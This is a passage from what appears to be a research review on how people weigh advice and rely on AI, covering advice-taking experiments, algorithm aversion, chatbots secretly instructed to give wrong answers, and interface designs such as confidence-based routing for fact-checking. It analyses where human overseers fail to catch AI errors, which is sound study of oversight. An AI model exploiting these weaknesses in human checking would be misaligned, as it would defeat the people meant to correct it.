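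The site records no retraction of the 2007 paper and no finding that anyone fabricated its data. A co-author's inability to check the data is a reason for doubt, but not evidence of fraud. Moore's statement gives no figures for the replication. If participants gave advice a weight of 0.3 on the easy task and 0.45 on the hard one, that would count against overweighting but support the weaker claim that people take more advice when a task is hard. If they gave it the same weight on both tasks, that would count against both claims.

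*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, by Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), is easy to confuse with this paper. It also failed to confirm a result of Gino's, but that result concerned how luck affects people's views of whether a decision was ethical, not advice. Researchers often cite a 2009 paper by Gino, Shang and Croson next to Gino and Moore (2007) as evidence that people take more advice on difficult tasks. The 2009 paper can't independently confirm the 2007 result, because Many Co-Authors lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for the 2009 paper's second and third experiments.

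### What other researchers found about difficulty

Wang and Du ran the closest independent test. Their participants guessed how many coins were in a glass from a photograph, saw an adviser's estimate and guessed again. Anyone whose estimate came within 10 percent of the true number won an extra notebook. The second of their three studies compared clear photographs with blurred ones, and the third compared an adviser described as trained with one described as untrained. Participants also rated their confidence in their own estimates and their trust in the advice on scales from 0 to 6.

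| Study and condition | People | Weight of advice | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: adviser not described | 50 | 0.24 | 3.43 | 2.22 |
| 2: clear photographs | 45 | 0.36 | 3.52 | 3.37 |
| 2: blurred photographs | 49 | 0.45 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| 3: untrained adviser | 53 | 0.20 | 3.01 | 1.75 |
| 3: trained adviser | 51 | 0.51 | 3.22 | 3.88 |

Blurring the photographs raised the weight people gave the advice from 0.36 to 0.45. Gino and Moore reported a change in the same direction, but people here still gave the advice slightly less weight than their own estimates. With 49 people in the blurred condition, the average could plausibly lie between about 0.39 and 0.51, so the study can't rule out equal weighting, but there is no sign that people gave the advice much more weight than their own estimates.

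The effect of blurring is also small and only just statistically significant. It added 0.09 to the weight participants gave to advice, less than the 0.12 difference between the first study and the clear-photograph condition of the second, which were nearly the same task. One difference was that participants in the second study began with two practice rounds in which they learned the true number. The weight differed by 0.31 between advisers described as trained and untrained, over three times the effect of blurring, but this was partly because the trained adviser's estimates were better.

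By Wang and Du's own estimates, lower confidence explains less than a third of the effect of blurring, although they attribute the effect to it. Blurring lowered people's confidence by half a point and left their trust in the advice unchanged. A one-point drop in confidence went with only 0.05 more weight on the advice, so the half-point drop accounts for about 0.025 of the 0.09 increase.

People who rely more on advice when photographs are blurred may be acting sensibly. In Wang and Du's first study, the advice was always 20 percent above or below the true number. If the second study used the same rule, blurring made participants' own estimates less accurate but left the advice as accurate as before. Suppose a participant's estimates and the advice are equally accurate at first, and blurring makes the participant's typical error 50 percent larger. The best weight to give the advice then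 rises from 0.5 to 0.69. A participant who raises that weight from 0.36 to 0.45 has moved in the right direction but is now further from the best weight.

Phillips and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depended on whether they compared participants or tasks. Their 177 participants judged the same 24 faces twice, once for age and once for trustworthiness, and received advice each time. On both tasks, participants who found the task harder gave the advice more weight. But participants rated trustworthiness as harder to judge than age, yet gave advice less weight when judging it (0.39, compared with 0.54 for age). Their confidence did not predict how much advice they took on either task, which doesn't fit well with Wang and Du's explanation.

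Phillips and colleagues define actual difficulty as the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice. When this distance was larger, participants took more advice about age but less about trustworthiness. A likely reason is that people interpret the distance differently in the two tasks. Someone who guesses that a face is 30 and is told it is 45 may suspect that they have misjudged it, while someone who finds a face honest and is told it looks shifty may just disagree. Agreement among participants was substantial for age and slight for trustworthiness, which fits this explanation.

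The weight of 0.54 that people gave to advice about age was far too low if individual errors are independent. The advice was the average guess of 154 people, so it would have 1/154 of the error variance of a single guess, and the best weight on it would be 154/155, or more than 0.99. Mistakes that everyone makes in the same direction don't change this, because they shift the average and each person's own guess equally. People could hardly have known to rely on the advice more, since the researchers told them nothing about where it came from.

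People's first estimates tend to be further from the advice when a task is hard, which complicates every comparison of easy and hard tasks. Yaniv found that people give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate. Someone who guesses that a place is 10 miles away will listen more readily to an adviser who says 15 than to one who says 80. But in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015), Schultze and colleagues found that participants who estimated the distances between European capitals discounted advice very close to their own estimate as well as advice very far from it. Making a task harder could therefore raise or lower the weight of advice simply by changing the gap between the advice and the first estimate. Wang and Du controlled for this gap statistically and still found an effect of blurring.

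The same problem can distort comparisons between groups of people. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* argues that earlier research on culture and advice often gave people in different countries questions that were not equally hard for them, so differences that looked cultural might have come from difficulty. When the researchers compared China and Germany on a task designed to avoid this, one group gave advice more weight on average, because its members more often averaged it with their own estimates, but people still used too little advice.

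### What an average weight can hide

Soll and Larrick (2009) found that when people revise an estimate after seeing someone else's, they tend either to choose one of the two or to average them. Averaging was more effective, which surprised the researchers. Choosing works well only if one estimate is much better than the other and the person can tell which. On the canal question, either answer is off by more than 35 years, while the midpoint is off by less than two. When both estimates are wrong in the same direction, the midpoint is less accurate than the better estimate but more accurate than the worse one, so averaging protects people who can't tell which is better.

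Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed three earlier sets of experiments and found the same three clusters in each. People ignored the advice, adopted it outright, or settled somewhere in between. In Himmelstein's model, a person first quickly decides whether to decline, adopt or compromise, and only those who compromise then make the more effortful decision of how far to move towards the advice.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to more than 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised, and they relatively rarely adopted advice outright. But responses varied a great deal across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The results, presented at a conference, do not compare easy and hard tasks.

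Such a comparison would be useful, because the same rise in the average can come from quite different changes in behaviour. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone who compromises goes exactly halfway:

| Task | Ignore the advice | Go halfway | Adopt it | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Hard, if more people compromise | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Hard, if more people adopt | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.35 |

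If the adviser is as accurate as the participants and their errors are independent, moving halfway toward the advice halves a person's error variance. Adopting the advice outright doesn't improve accuracy on average, because the advice is as uncertain as the person's own estimate. Advice reduces the group's average error variance by 25 percent in the second row but by only 15 percent in the third, the same as on the easy task, even though people in the third row take more advice.

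An overseer who must approve or reject an AI's answer can't compromise between that answer and their own. The advice experiments don't show whether someone who would usually compromise would approve or reject the answer instead.

### More advice on hard tasks, without a reversal

Some evidence that doesn't depend on Gino's data supports the weaker claim that people take more advice when a task is harder for them. Wang and Du found this with blurred photographs, and Phillips and colleagues found that advice-taking was linked to how hard each task felt. *Seeking advice* also cites research in which people relied more on advice when they said they knew less about the subject. The effect seems modest, and it can disappear when the harder task is a different kind of question, as the comparison between judging faces' ages and judging their trustworthiness shows.

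The evidence for a true reversal is much weaker. It comes from Gino and Moore's paper, and Moore is now unsure whether to believe the results. In Wang and Du's experiment, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 on the hard task. The highest weight in any condition was 0.51, for an adviser whom participants believed to be trained.

The pattern Helmer and colleagues found also makes a reversal look unlikely in general. If people who compromise move about halfway toward the advice on average, the overall weight can exceed 0.5 only when more people adopt the advice outright than ignore it, and outright adoption is relatively rare. A reversal could still happen on particular tasks, or with advisers who seem much more capable than the person they are advising.

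A good test would have advisers look at the same blurred photographs as the participants, so that the best weight to give advice stays at 0.5 however hard the task becomes. It would also count how many people ignore the advice, how many compromise and how many adopt it at each level of difficulty. If the weight people gave the advice levelled off near 0.5 as the photographs became harder to read, the result would favour Yaniv's explanation. If it kept rising, the result would favour Moore and Healy's.

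## Experiments on advice from algorithms and AI

People also take more advice from machines on hard tasks than on easy ones. It is less clear whether they take too much. They usually give an algorithm's advice too little weight in experiments where they revise an estimate, but in experiments with chatbots they often accept wrong answers, even on problems they could have solved themselves.

### Counting people in photographs

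Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran the most direct test of difficulty, in three preregistered experiments with about 1,500 online participants. Participants guessed how many people were in a photograph of a crowd, saw some advice, and guessed again.

Each participant saw five easy photographs and five hard ones, showing between 15 and 5,000 people. The easy photographs were corners of the hard ones, enlarged to the same size. Participants were slower, less confident and less accurate on the hard ones. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. The advised number was the same under both labels.

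Someone who ignores an algorithm may distrust algorithms or be too sure of her own guess. Bogert (2021), in *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms*, argues that earlier research often confused the two. The comparison with a crowd is meant to separate them. Overconfidence should make people discount a crowd's advice as well, so any difference between the labels must come from how people see the source.

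| Experiment | What set it apart | Extra weight for the algorithm on easy photographs | Further extra weight on hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each person saw only one label | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| 2 | Each person saw both labels | 0.027 (could be chance) | 0.038 |
| 3 | Half the advice was twice the true count | 0.059 | 0.037 |

Difficulty increased the weight people gave to an algorithm's advice more than the weight they gave to a crowd's, and this extra increase was consistent but small. In the first experiment, difficulty added 0.132 to the weight of the crowd's advice, over three times the extra increase for the algorithm's. By these estimates, someone who guesses that a photograph shows 1,000 people and then reads advice of 3,000 would move her guess 264 further toward a crowd's advice on a hard photograph than on an easy one, and 336 further toward an algorithm's.

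These results do not show that people relied on the algorithm too much, because people can prefer an algorithm to a crowd and still give both too little weight. In the first two experiments the advice was always the true count, so moving closer to it always helped. Participants could not know that, but they were told that even the crowd's advice was an average of 5,000 guesses, which deserves a weight close to 1.

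The third experiment is more relevant to oversight because some of its advice was badly wrong. On easy photographs, participants gave a crowd's count 0.11 less weight when it was double the true number, and an algorithm's count about 0.145 less. On hard photographs, the estimates imply that people gave doubled counts about as much weight as true ones. Difficulty only slightly increased people's preference for the algorithm, but it seems to have removed their ability to notice when the advice was wrong, since few people can tell a photograph of 2,000 people from one of 4,000, while anyone can tell 20 from 40.

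### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers had already disagreed about whether people trust algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how past students had ranked in their class, using details such as test scores and interview quality. Some participants first completed 15 practice cases and saw the errors in their own predictions, a statistical model's, or both. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own accuracy or the model's over the next ten cases.

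The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and nearly twice as large when they ranked US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it make better predictions than they did. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered their confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in that person in only one of four studies.

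One of the five studies also changed how easy the task seemed. Some participants earned a dollar whenever a prediction came within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to come within 5 or were paid according to their average error. The wider margin made the dollar easier to earn without making anyone more accurate, yet participants who had it were less likely to choose the model. They rated their confidence in their own predictions at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67 in the other groups, but were about as confident in the model as the other groups were.

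This fits Moore and Healy's account of easy tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the difference between the 20-percentile and 5-percentile groups could be due to chance. Participants also rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have used the rating to justify their choice.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from algorithms. They gave participants identical advice and varied only its stated source. When guessing a person's weight from a photograph, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if it supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.30 if it supposedly came from other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting a song's place in the charts, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting whether one stranger would be attracted to another. Asked to predict the attraction result, 119 academics expected on average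 that people would prefer human advice.

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also more confident in the model than in themselves until they saw its results. People's choices also depend on whose judgment the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's past results, 88 percent of participants chose the algorithm over another person's estimate, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. The subject can also matter, as in studies the researchers cite where people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's.

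Experts were more dismissive of advice than the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions and advice to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their work. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. Members of the public gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice from any source, and when it came from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

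Even people who prefer algorithms can use them too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. The best weight would have been about 0.5 for the person's advice and nearly 1 for the algorithm's. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

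The evidence on difficulty is less consistent. Logg and colleagues found that people who thought the weight-guessing task was harder did not take more advice, but everyone judged the same photograph, so this compares people rather than tasks. Bogert and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder. Beliefs about the adviser may explain some of the variation. In *Interacting with Man or Machine*, people solving reasoning puzzles did better with a human partner on simple puzzles and with an AI partner on difficult ones. Further experiments with human experts indicated that this depended on knowing that the partner reasoned correctly, not on knowing that it was a machine.

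### Hard tasks and people who overrate themselves

Some of the increase in people's reliance on AI when tasks are harder is sensible. Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, added visual noise to photographs that people classified with an AI's help. People relied on the AI more when they were less sure of their own answer, which is rational if the AI could still classify the noisy photographs well.

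Hard tasks can also make over-reliance look worse than it is. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a "stress test" that compares how often people are right before and after they see wrong advice, and applies it to data from five earlier studies. In one, by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024), 258 people planned trips at three levels of complexity and two kinds of uncertainty. When the AI was wrong, the share of people whose final answer was right ranged from 21 to 72 percent across the six conditions.

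Those final answers alone would exaggerate how much more gullible complex tasks make people, because participants' first answers, given before they saw the advice, varied in much the same way. On average, wrong advice lowered accuracy only from 47.3 to 45.7 percent. Once Liu allowed for the first answers, complexity had no reliable effect. With only 43 people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but people had already made most of the errors on hard trips on their own.

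People can also dismiss an AI's advice when a task is too hard for them. In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju), 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice. Participants who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little, plausibly because they saw no reason to defer to it.

The researchers also tried a tutorial. In Liu's reanalysis, among participants who had misjudged their own score, the tutorial reduced the average error in their estimates from 1.67 to 1.14. It made almost no difference to how often participants were right when the AI was wrong. Knowing that you are worse at logic than you thought does not help you find the flaw in a particular argument. It might still make you more willing to accept good advice, but this comparison does not measure that.

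### Misleading advice about art and skin disease

Two of Liu's other datasets, one on art and one on dermatology, show in more detail how people respond to wrong advice. In each, participants made 24 judgments, answering once before and once after seeing the AI's answer, which was wrong in five cases. The art participants were not experts, while the dermatology participants had an average of 15.5 years' experience in the field.

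| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |
| Abandoned a right first answer when the AI was wrong | 33% | 15% |

Liu warns against comparing the two groups directly, because both the tasks and the people differed. The results don't establish that expertise protected the dermatology participants, since they don't show how lay people would have handled the skin cases or how dermatologists would have handled the art.

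The last two rows suggest another reason for caution, because the dermatology participants resisted wrong advice more but also ignored right advice more. Neither group seems to have been good at telling right advice from wrong, since people abandoned right answers for wrong advice at least as readily as they corrected wrong answers with right advice. This comparison is rough because the right and wrong advice concerned different cases.

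People who lose less to bad advice can still benefit less from the AI overall. Suppose that both groups were also right about half the time on the 19 cases where the AI was right, and that nobody abandoned a right answer the AI agreed with. The average art participant would then gain 2.9 right answers from good advice and lose 0.9 to bad advice, a net gain of 2.0. The average dermatology participant would gain about 1.0 and lose 0.4, a net gain of about 0.6. In the real art data, participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

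In Liu's chess study, participants chose moves with the help of an AI, and in one group the AI's accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 percent after 20 problems. These participants' final choices were right 70 percent of the time in the ten problems before the change, 21 percent in the next five, and 33 percent in the five after that. Their first choices, made without the AI, showed no comparable drop. So people did come to rely less on the failing AI, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but only after their own accuracy had fallen almost to the AI's level.

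The dermatology data are unusual because they come from professionals. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance is about people with no special knowledge of the task.

### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

A chatbot gives an explanation as well as an answer, and people can consult it when they like. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents,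 but it costs 5 cents.

Some participants could consult ChatGPT while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without ChatGPT solved 45.8 percent of the problems. People with access to it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer wrongly. They consulted it on a little over half the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong.

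The figure of 79.8 percent overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, so many people would have given it anyway, and the experiment did not record their initial answers. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm. Across the two conditions, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it scored about 51 percent on average, slightly more than people without it and about the same as the deference baseline.

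More troublingly, people could have caught many of these errors. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat a dollar more, the total is $1.20, which takes a few seconds to work out. Overseers over-relied on advice even in tasks they were competent to do, which supports the view that people accept wrong answers partly to avoid the effort of checking.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them after every problem whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

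The extra motivation did not make a wrong chatbot less harmful, however, because it also helped people solve problems alone:

| | Without the chatbot | When the chatbot was wrong | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | −11.7 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | −18.7 |

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per problem cut unaided accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, but it did not make people consult the chatbot more. They opened it on 50 percent of problems under the limit and 54 percent without it, and they followed its wrong answers about equally often in both conditions. Across the three experiments, people who rejected a wrong answer from the chatbot were more likely to replace it with another wrong answer when they were under time pressure.

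### Questions that people can't check

The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* used questions that were hard to answer and check. The questions were about small visual details from films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI they used was almost always wrong.

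In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, compared with 3 percent for those who could ask the AI. The effect persisted when the AI's answer appeared on the screen unrequested. In another experiment, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

Even when each wrong answer lost them 10 cents and they saw a reminder of this before every question, people with AI said "I don't know" only 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for people without it. Following a doubtful answer is no worse than saying "I don't know" if errors carry no penalty, but with this penalty, a person who has no idea whether an answer is right should often decline to answer.

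These are some of the clearest cases of over-reliance on AI for hard questions, but they don't show that difficulty caused the over-reliance, because there were no easy questions for comparison. The researchers also chose questions that one AI model would get wrong. Three more advanced models often answered them correctly, although all three failed the hardest one. Participants may have deferred to the AI because they had learned that chatbots usually answer such questions correctly.

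### Feeling more capable after using AI

Access to AI can also make people more confident without making them better at judging their answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0 percent with the chatbot and 65.3 percent without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. When Shaw and Nave later asked about confidence after each problem, people were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) also reports research in which relying on outside systems led people to overestimate what they knew and mistake outside information for their own ability.

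A person can be confident in an answer because she trusts the AI that supplied it, without rating her own ability any higher. Bogert and colleagues' photograph experiment tests self-assessment better because participants rated their confidence in each first guess before seeing any advice on it. The groups advised by an algorithm and by a crowd were about equally confident on the first photograph. Across all ten photographs, the algorithm group was more confident in its first guesses and spent less time on them, but was no more accurate.

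Using AI may make hard tasks feel easier, which complicates the idea that people will defer to AI when a task feels hard. An overseer could then accept some wrong answers without checking them and dismiss right ones because she overrates her own ability.

### When people and AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than people alone when they were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

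An overseer who can accept or replace each of the AI's answers falls below the deference baseline only if she changes more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. So on tasks like this where the AI is better, a loss relative to that baseline means that her rejections did more harm than good, as in Berger and colleagues' pooled data.

When people are better than the AI, the baseline is their own unaided score. A gain then means that they accepted more useful corrections than harmful ones. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice on it, though the national security professionals' forecasts show that this isn't always true.

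The meta-analysis sorted experiments by whether people or the AI did better at the task, not by how hard people found it, and a task people find hard is not always one the AI does better. It covers experiments from before mid-2023, so it largely predates research on chatbots like the one Shaw and Nave used. As AI improves, more tasks fall into the group where the AI does better than people, and in that group human-AI combinations lost accuracy.

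## Experiments that change what the interface shows

Designers can change what an overseer sees, even though they usually can't make her more knowledgeable. They can add reasons for the AI's answer, show how confident the AI is, or hide the answer until she has thought about the question. Many experiments have tested whether such changes help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but few also varied how hard the task was.

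### Drawing the route through a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues varied task difficulty by changing the size of mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which led back to the start, and an AI suggested which one. Easy mazes were 10 squares wide, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 80 percent of the time at every size, so larger mazes were harder for people but didn't reduce the AI's accuracy.

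Half of the 340 people in the first study saw only the AI's suggested exit. They accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones, and the most on hard mazes. The other half also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. The drawn route made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard ones it led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions and choose the right exit more often.

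This fits the idea that people accept wrong answers partly to save effort, since a drawn route saves a lot of work in a large maze but little in a small one. The researchers had expected the drawn route to help on medium mazes too, but it didn't.

An explanation that is hard to follow doesn't save effort. In the second study, 170 more people got the AI's route as a written list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. At every level of difficulty, they accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people who got no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this on hard mazes accepted a wrong suggestion. This suggests that people don't defer to an answer they can see is wrong, though the group was very small.

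On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. They were also willing to give up pay for a drawn route that helped them check suggestions, and they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for it on medium mazes than on easy ones.

The rise in over-reliance with difficulty may partly reflect good judgment. In pilot tests, people solved 83.5 percent of mazes across all sizes. The researchers kept an easy maze only if every tester had solved it, so people probably solved less than 83.5 percent of the hard ones, and perhaps did worse than the AI. The researchers also didn't record people's first answers, so their figures for over-reliance include people who reached the AI's wrong exit on their own. They don't report how often people rejected correct suggestions, but accuracy on hard mazes rose, so any increase in that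 error must have been smaller than the benefit.

The drawn routes were also unusually good explanations, because the route for every wrong answer had a visible flaw. But an AI that recommends the wrong drug dose may give reasons that look fine to anyone but a pharmacist. Reading those reasons may take the overseer as much effort as reading the written list of moves, and she may still miss the error.

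### Making people think first

When designers can't make an AI's answers easier to check, they can still discourage people from accepting them without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such methods, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

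Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing groups, had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three designs gave similar results, so the researchers combined them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
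| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67 percent if the interface forced them to think. The AI was right on three times as many meals as it was wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

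Forcing therefore seems to have reduced some over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that made people's reliance more appropriate, but everyone in this experiment would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The researchers didn't vary difficulty, so their results can't show whether this tradeoff is better on hard tasks.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but not more mentally demanding. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who can choose their own tools may therefore avoid the ones that protect them from errors.

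Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among people who said they enjoy hard thinking, it cut over-reliance from 77 to 57 percent. Among the rest, over-reliance fell from 50 to 37 percent, which could be due to chance. The people who enjoy thinking were more accurate overall, but without forcing they accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions. They were also the group that liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

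### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

In both of these experiments, a person had to judge every answer. Confidence-based routing instead keeps the AI's answer when its confidence is high and leaves the decision to a person when it is low. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from replies by the company's Gemini chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

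The researchers built an AI that checked each sentence by splitting it into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

The AI was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences. The 475 people who checked them online without its help were right 75.1 percent of the time, or 80.6 percent when the researchers took a majority vote on each sentence. Yet on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI only 60.5 percent. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised total accuracy to 89.3 percent. The gain is the share of sentences that went to people,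 times their advantage on those sentences:

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Routing worked because different sentences were hard for people and for the AI. On the uncertain sentences, the AI's accuracy was 27 points below its overall average, while people's accuracy was only 9 points below theirs. If people's accuracy had also dropped by 27 points, routing would have made the results worse.

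Routing also prevents people from catching errors that the AI makes confidently. These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that no person reviewed. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5 percent.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate the gain. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the improvement is probably real. Routing depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, which may not hold on harder or more varied tasks.

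### Ten ways to show an AI's fact-check

People who decide alone can't over-rely on the AI, but they also can't use anything it found. Jain and colleagues therefore tested whether seeing some of the AI's work would help people with the uncertain sentences, even though the AI judged those sentences less well than people did. They split online raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different display.

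The displays combined up to five things: the AI's search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its judgment of whether the sentence was accurate, and its confidence. The last display was a simple form of debate that showed two full sets of reasoning for opposite judgments.

The table compares each group with people who judged the same sentences alone. "Better" and "worse" mark differences that were statistically significant.

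| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning (two displays, with and without confidence) | better | no clear change |
| Judgment only | better | no clear change |
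| Judgment and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 86%, better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | 84%, better | worse |
| Debate | no clear change | no clear change |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgment were right 69.8 percent of the time overall, which implies only about 45 percent when the AI was wrong. People working alone were right 61.5 percent of the time on the same sentences. Showing a confidence score didn't prevent the harm, although the AI's confidence was never above 62 percent on these sentences.

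Search results with evidence were the only display that reliably raised overall accuracy, from 67.3 to 73.3 percent. They reduced under-reliance without increasing over-reliance, perhaps because a quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, and people who see the quotation without that conclusion have to decide for themselves what it shows.

This result is weaker than it may look because the researchers compared nine displays with working alone. Nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong by luck about one time in five. Showing evidence alone was also reliably better than only two of the other displays, debate and judgment with confidence.

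The debate display neither helped nor harmed people. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, so people may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence about debate as a full protocol.

In a further test, people could double their pay by getting at least 80 percent of their answers right. With this bonus, people who worked alone scored 67.1 percent on the sentences the AI got wrong, up from 61.4 without it. People who were offered the same bonus but saw the AI's reasoning and judgment still did far worse on those sentences. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found that higher pay reduced over-reliance on AI in maze tasks. The results may differ because closer checking will reveal a wall in a maze but may not reveal the error in a doubtful factual claim.

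### When practice makes help unnecessary

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw search results and evidence. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5 percent of the uncertain sentences, which raised the overall accuracy of routing to 91.3 percent, two percentage points higher than with unaided people. However, this round was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided ratings came from the first round, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

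The final round was a fairer test because people from the same pool, by then more practised, worked with and without help over the same period. Without help, they judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. The table shows total accuracy when the AI decided the confident cases and a majority vote of these people decided the uncertain ones.

| What practised people saw on uncertain cases | Total accuracy with routing |
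|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgment and confidence | 88.9% |

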